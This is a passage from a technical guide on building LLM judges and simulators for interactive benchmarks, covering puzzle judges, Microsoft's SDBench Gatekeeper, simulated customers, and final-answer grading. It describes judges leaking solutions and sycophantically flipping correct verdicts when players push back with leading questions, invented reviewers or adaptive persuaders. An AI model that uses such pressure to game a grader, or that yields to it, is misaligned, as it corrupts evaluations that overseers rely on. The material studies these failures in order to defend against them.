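The reference solution needs a much harder argument. It takes the number of zeros in the list and subtracts a measure of how far the other numbers are from forming opposite pairs. For a list with no 0 and no opposites, this quantity starts at $-n$ and would have to reach $n$. Each move can add at most 2, so all $n$ moves would have to add exactly 2. Such moves never change whether the number of zeros is even or odd. The number of zeros starts at 0, which is even, and would have to end at $n$, which is odd, so the list can't reach all zeros in $n$ moves.

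The judge broke no rule, since both the question and the answer were allowed. But its "yes" in round 6 gave the player a different kind of help from a "yes" about Ah Xing. A player can learn what the child said only from the judge, whereas the mathematics problem is complete from the start and the player has to work out what follows from it. When the judge confirms the key fact, it does part of the reasoning that the test is supposed to measure. Restricting the judge to four labels doesn't prevent this, because the player can put the whole idea into the question and needs only a "yes".

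The player still had to think of the criterion itself, and it learned from five simpler guesses first. It could also have checked the idea on small lists without a judge. Many mathematics benchmarks would accept the same formula without a proof. So the game is reasonable evidence that the player can form and test conjectures, but little evidence of whether it could have justified this one. A builder who wants to measure that should require a proof in the final submission.

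### Comparing the judge with repeated attempts

Yue and colleagues compared these results with repeated sampling, in which the player writes several complete solutions independently and succeeds if any is correct. They chose the number of attempts so that the player would use roughly as many tokens as in the interactive version. This allowed one attempt for Grok-4.1-fast, two each for GPT-5-mini and Kimi-k2, four for DeepSeek-v3.2, five for Gemini-3-flash and eight for Qwen3-max.

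Accuracy with repeated sampling was roughly 20 to 50% lower. Yue and colleagues conclude that repeated sampling can underestimate a model's practical ability on a fixed budget.

That conclusion is too strong if it means what the model can do by itself. The interactive player gets answers from a judge that has read the solution, and the other player doesn't. The interactive player can also submit several answers and learn whether each is correct. Grok-4.1-fast had up to 20 rounds in the interactive version but only one attempt in the comparison, so it couldn't recover from a mistake there.

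It is also doubtful that the budgets match. The token count excludes the judge's tokens and probably private reasoning too, since Grok-4.1-fast averaged only 279 tokens per interactive game, which is barely enough to write out the questions.

The comparison does show that a knowledgeable judge helps a player with a limited budget a lot. To find out why, the builder could run the same games with a judge that hasn't seen the solution. If accuracy stayed high, the player would be benefiting mainly from working in steps and getting a second opinion. If it fell to the level of repeated sampling, the benefit would have come from the judge's access to the solution. Yue and colleagues don't report this test.

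### Testing a judge for leaks

A builder can measure a leak by keeping the player, puzzles and turn budget the same and changing only the wording of the judge's replies. The judge first chooses a label for each question. In one version of the game, a program sends the player that label alone. In the other, it sends the label with whatever the judge wrote around it. The leak is the difference in solve rates:

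$$\text{leak}=\text{solve rate with full replies}-\text{solve rate with bare labels}$$

A third version could add the judge's comments or markers to randomly chosen answers. If these helped as much as the real ones, the improvement would not come from information about the solution.

The test needs many puzzles. If a player solves about 30% of $N$ puzzles in each version and the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

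$$\sqrt{\frac{2(0.3)(0.7)}{N}}$$

The standard error of the difference between the two versions is 9.6 percentage points for 46 puzzles, so even a 15-point difference could easily be chance. For 400 puzzles, it is 3.2 points. Using the same puzzles in both versions should reduce the error somewhat.

The builder can test whether the labels give hints by changing the set of labels, for example by replacing "irrelevant" with "unknown". This doesn't work for hints the judge gives by reading a question generously, because those come from which label it chooses. To test for those, the builder can have the original judge answer the questions in one version of the test and a stricter judge, checked by a person, answer them in the other.

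Testing for leaks on finished games takes only one model call per transcript. The builder gives a new model the transcript, once with the judge's full replies and once with bare labels, and asks it for the solution. This will probably underestimate the leak, because the original player's later questions already reflect any hints it received. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* ran a similar test with Twenty Questions, giving the same finished dialogue to different models, and found that stronger models identified the target more reliably. A leak test would instead use the same model and vary the wording of the replies.

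Researchers have tried several parts of the full test. Zhou and colleagues removed the marker, but with only one player model and one run. The comparison of oracles changed which truthful answer the player received, in tasks where a program could compute it. Rontogiannis and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, compared scores with and without guidance, but neither group included a version in which the model learned only that its answer was wrong, so their results combine the effect of the hints with that of another attempt. Yue and colleagues swapped the judge model, which can change its accuracy, strictness and habits all at once. None of these studies kept the labels fixed and changed only the words around them. A builder who saves the judge's raw replies could do this with little more work than playing the games again.

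## When the judge must answer in sentences

If a player asks how old Ah Xing is, none of the labels fits, and the truthful reply, "nearly 30", gives away most of the puzzle. Situation puzzles avoid this problem by allowing only yes-or-no questions. Other evaluations can't do that, because a player that orders a blood test needs the result, and one that helps an airline customer has to find out which flight the customer wants to change.

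A program can easily check that a reply is one of four words, but not that a paragraph about a patient contains only what the player asked for. Builders usually replace the label set with three rules. The judge answers only the question asked. Where it can, it answers by quoting the case file or picking from a list of facts. It refuses requests too vague to have a definite answer.

### The Gatekeeper

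Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) has one of the most fully described judges of this kind. Nori, Daswani and colleagues built the benchmark by turning 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into games (*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 2025). The player starts with a summary of two or three sentences. In each turn it can ask questions, order tests or give its one final diagnosis. Tests cost what a large US health system charges, and each round of questions counts as a $300 visit, so a player that orders every test gets a poor cost score.

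The judge, called the Gatekeeper, runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and sees the whole case file, including the diagnosis. It only answers requests, and a separate model rules on the final submission. Physicians devised its rules, which amount to these steps:

1. Check that the request is specific. "CBC", a complete blood count, gets a result, while "blood work" is too vague.
2. Work out what a clinician could legitimately learn from the request. The Gatekeeper withholds scans until the player orders them, and it reveals a finding that proves one particular disease only in response to the exact test for it.
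3. Find the answer in the case file and report it in clinical language.
4. If the file has no answer, invent a realistic one that fits the rest of the case, without marking it as invented.
5. Leave out interpretations, diagnostic opinions and hints.

A player can send several questions at once, and the Gatekeeper answers each under its own number. The numbering helps the player match answers to questions. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test in which agents sometimes have to ask the user for missing information, lists as a typical agent error asking several questions in one step and then losing track of which reply belongs to which. Answering in sentences also removes most of the trouble with two-part questions, because the Gatekeeper can state which part is true.

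### Why the Gatekeeper invents findings

In pilot studies, many requests were for details that the published cases didn't contain. The Gatekeeper at first replied "Not Available", but Nori and colleagues found that this revealed which lines of inquiry departed from the published case and discouraged players from pursuing reasonable alternatives.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much a missing result can reveal. Suppose the player thinks diseases A and B equally likely and orders the decisive test for A. Doctors tend to write up the tests that mattered, so the file includes this test in 80% of cases where the patient has A but only 20% where the patient has B. If the reply is "Not Available", the probability of A becomes

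$$\frac{0.5\times 0.2}{0.5\times 0.2+0.5\times 0.8}=0.2$$

The player has gone from 50% to 20% without learning anything about the patient.

The phrase may also affect how long a player keeps asking. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Case Mix and Protocol Constraints in Diagnostic Language Model Conversations*, studied released conversations from another diagnostic test, MedR-Bench, covering 957 case reports. They examined whether a first reply that no relevant test information was available was associated with reaching the limit of five responses. They point out that when a model stops depends on the simulator and the protocol as well as on the model, and that overall scores don't separate the three.

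A judge for Ah Xing's puzzle would be wrong to invent an answer about whether he lives alone, because "unknown" is an honest reply. Inventing a patient's test result is different, because every patient has a blood count, even if nobody published it. Reporting "normal" for every unlisted test would be simpler, but it would often be false for a seriously ill patient and could rule out the right disease.

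### An invented biopsy

Nori and colleagues print the transcript of a game in which each of the Gatekeeper's answers is tagged as real or synthetic. Players never see these tags. The patient is a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling and thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels. The player is MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, in which one language model simulates a panel of five doctors.

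Of the Gatekeeper's first 20 answers, 12 were synthetic, and these did much to steer the game:

| Request | Answer | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Does she smoke or drink? | No tobacco, three glasses of wine a week | real |
| Why did she start desmopressin? | Specialists had confirmed central diabetes insipidus | synthetic |
| IgG4, an antibody, in the blood | 62 mg/dL, within the normal range | synthetic |
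| Inflammation markers | ESR 70 mm/hr, CRP 47.1 mg/L | real |
| Tissue biopsy | Foamy cells, positive for CD68 and negative for CD1a | synthetic |
| X-rays of the leg bones | Symmetrical hardening of the shafts | synthetic |

The player's leading diagnosis was IgG4-related disease until the antibody test came back normal. The player then switched to Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare condition in which immune cells called histiocytes build up in the tissues. It wrote that foamy cells positive for CD68 and negative for CD1a would prove this diagnosis, and that symmetrical hardening of the long bones would strongly suggest it. The Gatekeeper's next reply contained both findings.

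The Gatekeeper knew the diagnosis, so if the woman had Erdheim-Chester disease, as her symptoms suggest, it may have followed its rules and invented the results that the right tests would have shown. Or it may have read the player's notes, which appear in the same message as the request, and written what the player expected. When the player is on the right track, both explanations fit the same result, so one game isn't enough to tell which is correct. A builder could find out by inserting notes that favour a wrong diagnosis and ordering the same biopsy. Removing the player's notes before the judge sees the message is safer still.

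Even a Gatekeeper that ignores the notes may make cases too easy. Real test results are often ambiguous, and a model that knows the diagnosis may write clearer results than a laboratory would.

Two of the rules conflict in the same game. While taking the patient's history, the player asked whether she had had any scans and what they showed. The Gatekeeper described two CT scans and an MRI, all real, although its rules withhold imaging until the player orders it. A doctor could have read those results in her records, so the answer is defensible, but it let the player get the results of three scans by asking a question instead of ordering them. The prompt should state whether the imaging rule covers scans that already exist.

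### What the physicians checked

A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's answers, some real and some synthetic. They looked for clues to the diagnosis, findings from tests the player hadn't ordered, interpretations, and decisive results that came too early. They flagged eight (1.6%) as potentially problematic, but after discussing these as a group, they decided that none had leaked the diagnosis.

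Finding no leaks in 508 answers is good evidence that the rules against saying too much mostly work, but the true leak rate could still be about 0.6%. The physicians who played the benchmark made about 14 requests per case, so with a 0.6% leak rate, roughly 8% of games would contain a leak, assuming leaks occur independently.

The 1.6% is not the judge's overall error rate, because the listed problems all concern answers that reveal too much. It would not count an answer that contradicted the case file, or two invented results that contradicted each other. In the printed game, the invented answer about urine gives 8 to 10 voids a day of 300 to 400 ml each, which makes 2.4 to 4 litres, but then puts the total at 2.5 to 3 litres. That slip is harmless, but a larger one might not be.

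### The Science study

Microsoft's researchers published a newer evaluation in *Science* on October 22, 2026. It kept the 304 journal cases and added more typical ones from a database of emergency admissions. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
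| Journal cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

Physicians scored 14 percentage points higher when they could use textbooks and online references, so a player's result depends on what it may consult besides the judge. The comparison was with individual physicians, not teams of specialists. EconoTimes points out that the simulation also doesn't show how well patients would do. Physicians checked 508 answers before the emergency cases were added to the benchmark, so their check doesn't show whether the judge's answers on those cases are reliable.

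Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, criticised multiple-choice tests of medical AI by saying, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (Lapid 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*). His criticism also applies to the Gatekeeper. Its first answer in the printed game lists ten symptoms in clinical terms, several with dates, and patients don't talk like that. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will answer MAI-DxO's questions, which should show how much the system depends on tidy replies.

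### Simulated patients

Other medical tests also use a model to play the patient, but limit its answers in other ways. *AgentClinic* separates the patient, who describes symptoms, from a second model that reports measurements. The patient model doesn't receive the diagnosis, so it can't reveal it, although it may still describe the symptoms too helpfully. The player gets 20 interactions with the two models before it must answer. The main comparison used GPT-4 as the patient for every player, and another experiment kept GPT-4 as the doctor and changed the patient model. That experiment is worth copying because it directly shows how much a player's score depends on which model answers its questions.

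MediQ, from 2024, uses shorter cases, which Nori and colleagues describe as multiple-choice exam questions of a few sentences, compared with several pages for a journal case. Its players can question the patient but can't order tests. In the strictest version of the patient, a model first splits the record into single facts and then replies with those that answer the question.

MediQ's developers assessed the patient's replies for factual accuracy and relevance, which can come apart. Suppose the player asks whether the woman in the printed game smokes. "She drinks three glasses of wine a week" is accurate but irrelevant, and "she gave up ten years ago" is relevant but false. A builder can measure accuracy as

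$$\text{factual accuracy}=\frac{\text{statements in the replies that the record supports}}{\text{all statements in the replies}}$$

Relevance needs a separate check on whether each reply answers its question, ideally with a penalty for anything extra.

This formula doesn't suit the Gatekeeper because it would count an invented blood result as an error even when the result is sensible. A reviewer has to check whether an invented finding contradicts the record or an earlier answer, and whether a patient with this disease could plausibly have it. Only someone with medical training can judge whether the finding is plausible.

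### Simulated customers

Tests of tool-using agents have the same problem outside medicine. In τ-bench and its successors, the model being tested is a customer-service agent that can look up and change records, and another language model plays the customer. The customer model has instructions, hidden from the agent, about what the customer wants. Unlike the Gatekeeper, it also opens the conversation and can complain, change the subject or give up.

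Two checks from 2026 found few errors in the customers' replies. Reviewers for *AppWorld-UL* read 312 replies, asking whether a person with the same information would have responded similarly, and rejected four (1.3%). For *τ-Knowledge*, two annotators with customer-service expertise labelled every customer message in 194 conversations. Four conversations (2.1%) contained an error that could stop even a perfect agent from succeeding, such as made-up verification details or contradictory demands.

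These two rates measure different things. If 1.3% of replies are wrong and errors are independent, about 12% of ten-reply conversations contain at least one wrong reply. The annotators for *τ-Knowledge* counted only errors serious enough to block success and labeled minor inconsistencies separately.

### How many failures the simulator causes

Even a low simulator error rate can account for a large share of the failures, and that share grows as players improve. If the simulated customer causes 2% of conversations to fail, it accounts for one failure in 30 for a player that fails 60% of the time, but two in five for a player that fails 5% of the time. In *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of these tests, GLM-5.2 solved 98.2% of the telecom tasks. Its 1.8% failure rate is lower than a 2% simulator error rate would produce alone.

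Studies that sort failures by cause attribute a larger share to the user than the error rates suggest. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Terra to read failed conversations from τ²-Bench and label the main cause of each failure, and a researcher audited the labels. The second column below is apparently the share of failures caused by the user. The last column leaves out failures caused by the user or the test environment.

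| Who played the user | Failures caused by user | Success | Adjusted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21% | 61% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain | 35% | 40% | 53% |
| UserLM | 75% | 22% | 70% |

People caused about a fifth of the failures too, so a simulated customer that never makes a mistake would be unrealistic. Realism doesn't justify mistakes by a puzzle judge or a Gatekeeper, because its role is to supply the facts, not to simulate a fallible person.

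UserLM, a method for imitating real users, spoiled most of the failed conversations. Once the adjustment removes those, the agent succeeds about as often as it does with people. With plain Llama, the gap to people is 21 points before the adjustment and 22 after, so Llama's effect on the agent must go beyond the failures that would be attributed to it.

The researcher changed only one of the last 100 labels from GPT-5.6 Terra. The labels may be less accurate than this suggests, because someone who sees a plausible label first is likely to accept it. Independent labelling would be a better test.

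*Lost in Simulation* (2026) hand-labelled 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, matched for difficulty. The agent was responsible for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users, substantially more than with people. So simulators can also make agents look worse at carrying out instructions than they are, while hiding the misunderstandings that real customers cause. Agents left out required information or added wrong information in 31.4% of cases with simulated users, compared with 12.2% to 23.6% with different groups of people.

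The simulator's prompt may matter as much as its model. *J-tau* had more failures attributed to the simulated user than SEATau, another Japanese adaptation of the tests, especially in retail. *J-tau* points to the different prompts as an explanation. Fewer simulator failures didn't always mean higher scores. Kimi-K3 scored 69.0% on SEATau's retail tasks and 49.1% on *J-tau*'s, but six other models scored lower on SEATau than on *J-tau*, one of them by 39 points.

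None of these counts catches a customer that is too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks, using the same agent. The simulators gave more information up front and pushed back less when a conversation went wrong. Each message may be true and in character, so an annotator would pass it. But if the customer volunteers the booking number, the new date and the preferred seat in the first message, the agent doesn't need to ask for them.

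### Selecting facts or writing text

A judge that selects from a list of checked facts is much easier to review than one that writes freely, and it can't reveal anything that isn't on the list. Splitting the facts finely further limits what each answer reveals, since a single entry reading "dry cough, fever and weight loss" would give all three symptoms to a player that asked only about the cough.

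Selecting answers from a list doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the mismatched findings in MT-InfoSeek showed. It also fails when the list has no suitable entry, which would have happened for 12 of the first 20 answers in the printed SDBench game. If the judge then replies that the fact is missing, it brings back the leak that Nori and colleagues were trying to remove.

Free-text replies can answer every request and sound more natural, but someone has to read whole replies to find errors. They can also be unfair to players, because if the Gatekeeper invents the result of an unpublished test separately for each player, one may get a clearer result than another.

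Most of this conflict disappears if the builder separates inventing a finding from talking to the player. One model, which knows the diagnosis but never sees the player's messages, writes results for the tests that players are likely to order. A physician reviews these results, which then go on the list of facts. A second model, which doesn't know the diagnosis, picks a fact from the list and puts it into a sentence. When a player orders a test that isn't on the list, the first model receives only the name of the test and the results already on file, and the program stores its answer for every later player.

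For a simulated customer, the list should also record when the customer may reveal each fact. The customer can withhold the booking number until the agent asks for it, but should state the complaint in the first message.

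## When the player disputes an answer or asks leading questions

Suppose the player's theory is that the child recognised Ah Xing as a lost relative. The player can build this theory into a question ("Since the child recognised him, was he moved?"), ask again after a "no", or object that the "no" can't be right. None of this changes the hidden truth, so it shouldn't change the judge's answers. But language models tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, even when that person is wrong, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. A judge built on such a model may give in to the player.

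Repeating a question in different words can get a wrong answer even from a judge that isn't sycophantic. If a judge wrongly answers "yes" to 3% of the rewordings of a false theory, and its errors are independent, a player that tries five rewordings has a $1-0.97^5$ chance, or about 14%, of getting at least one false "yes". Comparing new answers with stored ones catches many of these errors, but pressure from the player needs other remedies.

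### Nine models under pressure

The broadest test of this is *Jagged Judges*, which researchers at Meta published in August 2026. They had nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI grade finished texts. The models decided, for example, whether a chatbot's reply was safe, whether a passage was toxic and whether an AI had written it. They answered each of seven such questions on both a yes/no scale and a five-point scale, for a total of 14 tasks.

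Each model first gave a baseline verdict with no pressure. The researchers then tried to change it in three ways:

- **Meaningless changes:** They repeated the request, added a random string of characters to it, or swapped the order of two opposing arguments.
- **Scripted challenges:** They asked "Are you sure?", gave a counterargument, cited an expert who disagreed, or cited three reviewers who all disagreed. Each challenge ran for up to ten turns, and another version mixed all four.
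- **An adaptive persuader:** Another model read the judge's replies and wrote a new objection each turn, for up to ten turns.

A yes/no verdict counted as changed if it flipped, and a five-point verdict if it moved at least two places.

Meaningless changes altered 2–9% of verdicts, depending on the model. The paper's headline figures are 25–71% for scripted pushback and 62–91% for the adaptive persuader, depending on the task. The 25–71% range matches only the results on yes/no tasks with the most effective script, the three invented reviewers. The counterargument script changed just 2% of verdicts on one five-point task. The 62–91% range counts a verdict as changed if any of three persuader models changed it, and one persuader alone changed about half the verdicts.

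Where correct labels existed, 56–63% of the verdict changes under scripted challenges moved away from the correct label, as did 70% of those under the adaptive persuader.

### Yes/no and five-point verdicts

The two scales behaved very differently at first, but less so by the tenth turn. These are the shares of verdicts that had changed:

| Challenge | Yes/no, turn 1 | Yes/no, turn 10 | Five-point, turn 1 | Five-point, turn 10 |
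|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Expert who disagrees | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Three reviewers who disagree | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| All four mixed | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

A verdict on a five-point scale can move from 4 to 3, which doesn't count as a change, and then to 2, which does. A yes/no verdict has no halfway point, so a single challenge either flips it or leaves it unchanged. *Jagged Judges* concludes that yes/no verdicts tend to flip on the first turn or never. That fits the results for the counterargument and the expert, but many of the adaptive persuader's flips came later.

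A puzzle judge's "yes" and "no" resemble the yes/no scale, so even one objection risks changing the judge's answer. Labels such as "unknown" may also let a persistent player move the judge from "no" to "unknown" and then to "yes".

### Stable when repeated, unstable when challenged

Claude 4.6 Opus altered only 2% of its verdicts in response to meaningless changes, the fewest of the nine models, but it kept just 51% of its verdicts on average across the ten-turn tests. Grok-4.1 Reasoning altered the most, at 9%, yet it kept 81% under pressure, more than any other model.

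Asking a judge the same question repeatedly measures how much its answers vary at random, but not how readily it defers to a player who objects. A builder who asks every question ten times and gets the same answers would still need to dispute some of them to learn whether the judge gives in.

Repetition was somewhat better at identifying unstable items. When an item's verdict varied across repeats, it was also more likely to change under pressure (an average correlation of 0.42). Disagreement among the nine models' baseline verdicts predicted these changes better (0.59), which is another reason to clarify the reference wherever its readers disagree.

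### Why most changes are for the worse

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) found a similar pattern with two older graders, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which were asked to choose the better of two responses. The graders changed their choice in 1% of cases when the comparison was repeated, but in 49% when a challenge favoured the other response. Of the changes that could be checked against human preferences, 64% were harmful.

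The graders did change wrong choices slightly more often than right ones, 54% against 45%. Most changes were still harmful because 68% of the choices were right to begin with. If $a$ is the share of answers that start out right, $r$ the share of right answers that change and $w$ the share of wrong answers that change, then

$$\text{harmful share of changes}=\frac{ar}{ar+(1-a)w}=\frac{0.68\times 0.45}{0.68\times 0.45+0.32\times 0.54}\approx 0.64$$

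When a judge is more accurate, a larger share of its changes are harmful. With the same rates of change, a judge that is right 95% of the time would make 94% of its changes for the worse. Even if it resisted well, changing only 6% of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, about 70% of the changes would be harmful, and disputing every answer would lower its accuracy from 95% to 91.8%.

Dutta and Moharir also ran a version in which the challenge favoured one response regardless of the grader's first choice. Only 19% of choices changed, and they moved away from the favoured response about as often as towards it. The graders may have been reacting more to being challenged than to the argument.

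### Does holding the solution protect the judge?

The rates in *Jagged Judges* probably don't apply to a puzzle judge, partly because the researchers chose borderline items. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, scripted challenges changed 12–20% of yes/no verdicts, compared with 18–29% on the borderline items. The adaptive persuader did just as well on both. The tasks were also limited to safety and text classification, where people often disagree. The most important difference is that no judge had a reference answer. A model deciding whether an AI wrote a passage has only stylistic clues, while Ah Xing's judge can reread in its reference answer that he is nearly 30.

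Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, come closer to the puzzle judge's situation. They asked five open-weight models 500 medical questions and had a simulated user make a false claim, either in the question itself or as a challenge to a correct answer. In half the trials, the model's instructions included the verified answer. Even then, the models sometimes endorsed the false claim:

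| Model, with the verified answer | Claim in the question | Challenge after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.02% | 0.25% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.10% | 2.02% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.13% | 8.20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.83% | 9.17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 1.61% | 11.96% |
| All five | 1.3% | 6.3% |

Without the verified answer, the overall rates were 3.7% and 7.8%. The verified answer seems to help much less against challenges, but this comparison probably understates its benefit. The challenge trials include only questions that the model first answered correctly, so a model given the verified answer is challenged on more of the difficult ones. After adjusting for differences between questions and models, Ping and colleagues found that the odds of giving in to a challenge were 2.3 times as high without the verified answer.

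A reference helps, and choosing a good model helps at least as much, but neither makes it safe to let the player argue. GPT-OSS-120B's near-perfect result should be treated with a little caution because the same model also graded all the replies, though its grades agreed well with human labels.

There is no obvious type of objection to filter out. Objections involving invented reviewers were the most effective in *Jagged Judges*, but in the medical trials a challenge with no evidence succeeded more often (8.7%) than one citing several fabricated sources (5.7%). When the fabricated sources appeared in the opening question, they made the models give in more.

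When challenged, two of the models gave in less than 2% of the time if they spent little of their written reasoning re-examining their earlier answer, and about 77% of the time if they spent over 40% of it doing so. The cause is unclear, because a model that is already giving in may write more about its earlier answer. Still, the pattern is a reason to have a reviewer go back to the hidden truth instead of asking it, "Was your last answer right?"

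### Leading questions

The medical trials suggest that a false claim inside a question is less dangerous than a later challenge, but smaller differences in wording can matter too. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) asked 106 models for one-word answers about personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. The models answered "yes" 48% of the time to "Is Luna the better choice?", 41% to "Luna is the better choice, right?" and 68% to "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" Saying "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question raised agreement by 24 percentage points.

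Ending a question with "right?" reduced agreement mostly in newer models, while older models tended to agree more. A player that often ends its questions this way could therefore get too many "no" answers from one judge and too many "yes" answers from another.

Parikh's questions have no correct answers, so their wording could influence the responses unusually easily. It should sway a judge much less when the judge can read the answer in the hidden truth. The risk is greatest when the reference leaves a question open, such as whether Ah Xing had met the child before, and when the player's idea is nearly right and a generous judge could answer either way. Neither Parikh nor Ping and colleagues tested a judge that answers yes-or-no questions about a hidden story, so the size of the effect on such a judge is unknown.

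Rewriting the player's assertions as questions seems to work better than warning the judge not to be sycophantic. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that three models showed almost no sycophancy when asked a question and much more when the user asserted the same idea, especially with "I am convinced". Telling the model not to be sycophantic helped, having it turn the assertion into a question before replying helped more, and having a separate model do the rewriting helped most. The topics were debatable and the scores measured things like flattery and excessive agreement, so the experiment doesn't show that rewriting prevents false answers, but it takes little enough extra work to be worth doing anyway.

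### Keeping the argument away from the judge

The simplest protection is to allow no appeals. Every message from the player must be a question or a final submission, and the program answers an objection with a fixed request for a yes-or-no question. The player's instructions should state this rule and whether an objection uses up a round.

The rule also makes scoring fairer, because if the judge hears appeals, the score partly measures how persuasive the player is. In *Jagged Judges*, GPT-5.4 got other companies' models to change 62% of their verdicts, compared with 47% for Claude 4.6 Opus and 36% for Grok-4.1 Reasoning. When the judge was also Claude, Claude's figure rose to 70%, so a player might do better because the judge runs on the same model.

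Leading questions can still reach the judge, so a separate model should rewrite each message before the judge sees it. The same call that makes the question stand alone can do this. The rewriting model should have no access to the hidden truth, or it might steer the question towards the solution.

| Player's message | What the judge receives |
|---|---|
| "I'm certain the child is a lost relative. That's why he's happy, right?" | Is Ah Xing happy because the child is a lost relative? |
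| "That 'yes' must be wrong, since any child can spot an adult. Did it really misjudge his age?" | Did the child misjudge Ah Xing's age? |
| "As you confirmed, they had met before. Was it at the school?" | Had Ah Xing met the child before, and was it at the school? |

If the rewriter dropped the third message's claim about an earlier meeting, the judge could not reject it and the player would go on treating it as true. Turning the claim into part of the question lets the judge answer it under the rule for two-part questions.

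The judge should also not see the player's reasoning or notes. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight models the same counterargument either as a user's reply or side by side with the model's original answer. Seven accepted it more often when it came as a reply. When its original answer was right, Llama-3.3-70B switched 80% of the time in conversation but 43% in the comparison. The bare statement "The answer should be C" persuaded the models 84.5% of the time on average, more often than a full argument did.

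### Reviewing suspected errors

Some objections are right, so banning appeals would leave some mistakes uncorrected. In *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025), 137 of 185 student appeals (74%) led to a different grade. Students chose what to appeal, and the language models that helped review the appeals may have wrongly accepted some, so 74% isn't the graders' error rate, but it is still far too high to justify ignoring all appeals.

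The builder can log each objection and review the answer outside the conversation. Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side comparison is a good basis for this review, since it corrected more errors than any form of rebuttal, even after subtracting the new errors it introduced. A reviewing model in a fresh session gets the hidden truth, the rewritten question and the two competing answers in random order. It isn't told which answer the judge gave or what the player argued. To overturn an answer, it must quote the passage in the hidden truth that the answer contradicts. This follows Dutta and Moharir's suggestion that a judge should name a substantive error before changing its answer. A person then confirms the change, and the log records both answers and the passage.

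If the reviewer can't find such a passage, the judge's answer stands. In mathematics, though, the reference itself may be wrong, and the player's argument may be the best evidence of that. A person should therefore read the argument, separately from the review of the judge's answer.

Reviewing only the disputed answers would miss some errors. A player will dispute a "no" that rules out the theory it favours, but it has no reason to dispute a false "yes" that supports that theory. Players that object more often would also get more of the judge's errors corrected. The review should therefore include undisputed answers from every player's games. When an error is found, the builder should check every other game in which a player asked the same question.

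## Ruling on the final answer, and the known biases of graders

A player that can't argue with the judge can still submit an explanation, and the judge must decide whether it matches the hidden truth. This is ordinary grading with a reference answer, so the research on graders applies to it more directly than to the judge's answers during the game.

### What counts as the same explanation

No player words its explanation exactly as the reference does, so the judge needs a list of the points that must match. For Ah Xing, the author might require that the child took him for a pupil and that he was pleased to look so young. His exact age, the question about his class and the threat would be optional.

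| Submission | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The child took him for a schoolboy, and he was flattered to look so young | correct | It has both required points |
| The child said something that flattered him | incorrect | It is true but leaves out what the child believed |
| The child threatened him, and he enjoyed looking like a fighter | incorrect | The detail is right and the cause is wrong |
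| The child took him for a schoolboy or a lost relative, and either would please him | incorrect | It offers two explanations |
| The child took him for a schoolboy, and he was flattered to look so young because his wife had just left him | depends on the rules | It adds a claim that the reference doesn't settle |

The last row needs a separate rule, and the practical choice is to ignore additions that don't contradict the reference, because players often embellish.

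The brothers game that Yue and colleagues print in full shows that a ruling can depend on one detail. In round 17, the player submitted that the narrator used to sleep in the middle, couldn't sleep once one side of the bed was empty, and killed his remaining brother so that the body would fill the gap. The judge ruled this incorrect. In the hidden explanation, the narrator wants to fill both sides of the bed, and the judge accepted a submission that included this in round 20. That submission still didn't mention that the two brothers were twins, and it gave a feeling of being squeezed as the motive, which isn't in the hidden explanation.

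The rejection is defensible, but the puzzle is essentially about why the narrator killed his brother, and the first submission had largely answered that. A judge that checked only the motive would have ended the game three rounds earlier. If the player had first submitted in round 20, the choice of standard would have decided whether it solved the puzzle, and on a set of 46, one puzzle changes the score by 2.2 percentage points.

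A list of required points sets the standard before the game starts. The judge can check each point in a separate call, and a program can accept the submission only if every point is present. Complete submissions are then wrongly rejected more often than they would be with a single check. If each check has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a complete submission with three required points fails $1-0.98^3$, or about 6%, of the time. A submission that lacks one point passes about 2% of the time.

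### What a ruling tells the player

By round 17, the player in the brothers game had received "yes" to questions about the narrator's motive, but it had asked nothing about what he did after the killing. When the judge rejected the submission, the mistake was most likely in the part the player hadn't checked. Its next two questions were about that part, and both got "yes".

A submission therefore works like a yes-or-no question that can also win the game. If the player gives its explanation a 25% chance of being right, the ruling provides about 0.81 bits of information on average. At 5%, it provides about 0.29 bits, much less than a well-chosen question. Yue and colleagues count a submission or a question as one round, which seems fair. If submissions didn't count, a player could try a long list of explanations without using any rounds.

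Repeated submissions also give the judge more chances to accept a wrong explanation. Suppose it does so 2% of the time, independently. A player that submits one wrong explanation has a 2% chance of a false "correct", and a player that submits ten has a chance of

$$1-0.98^{10}\approx 18\%$$

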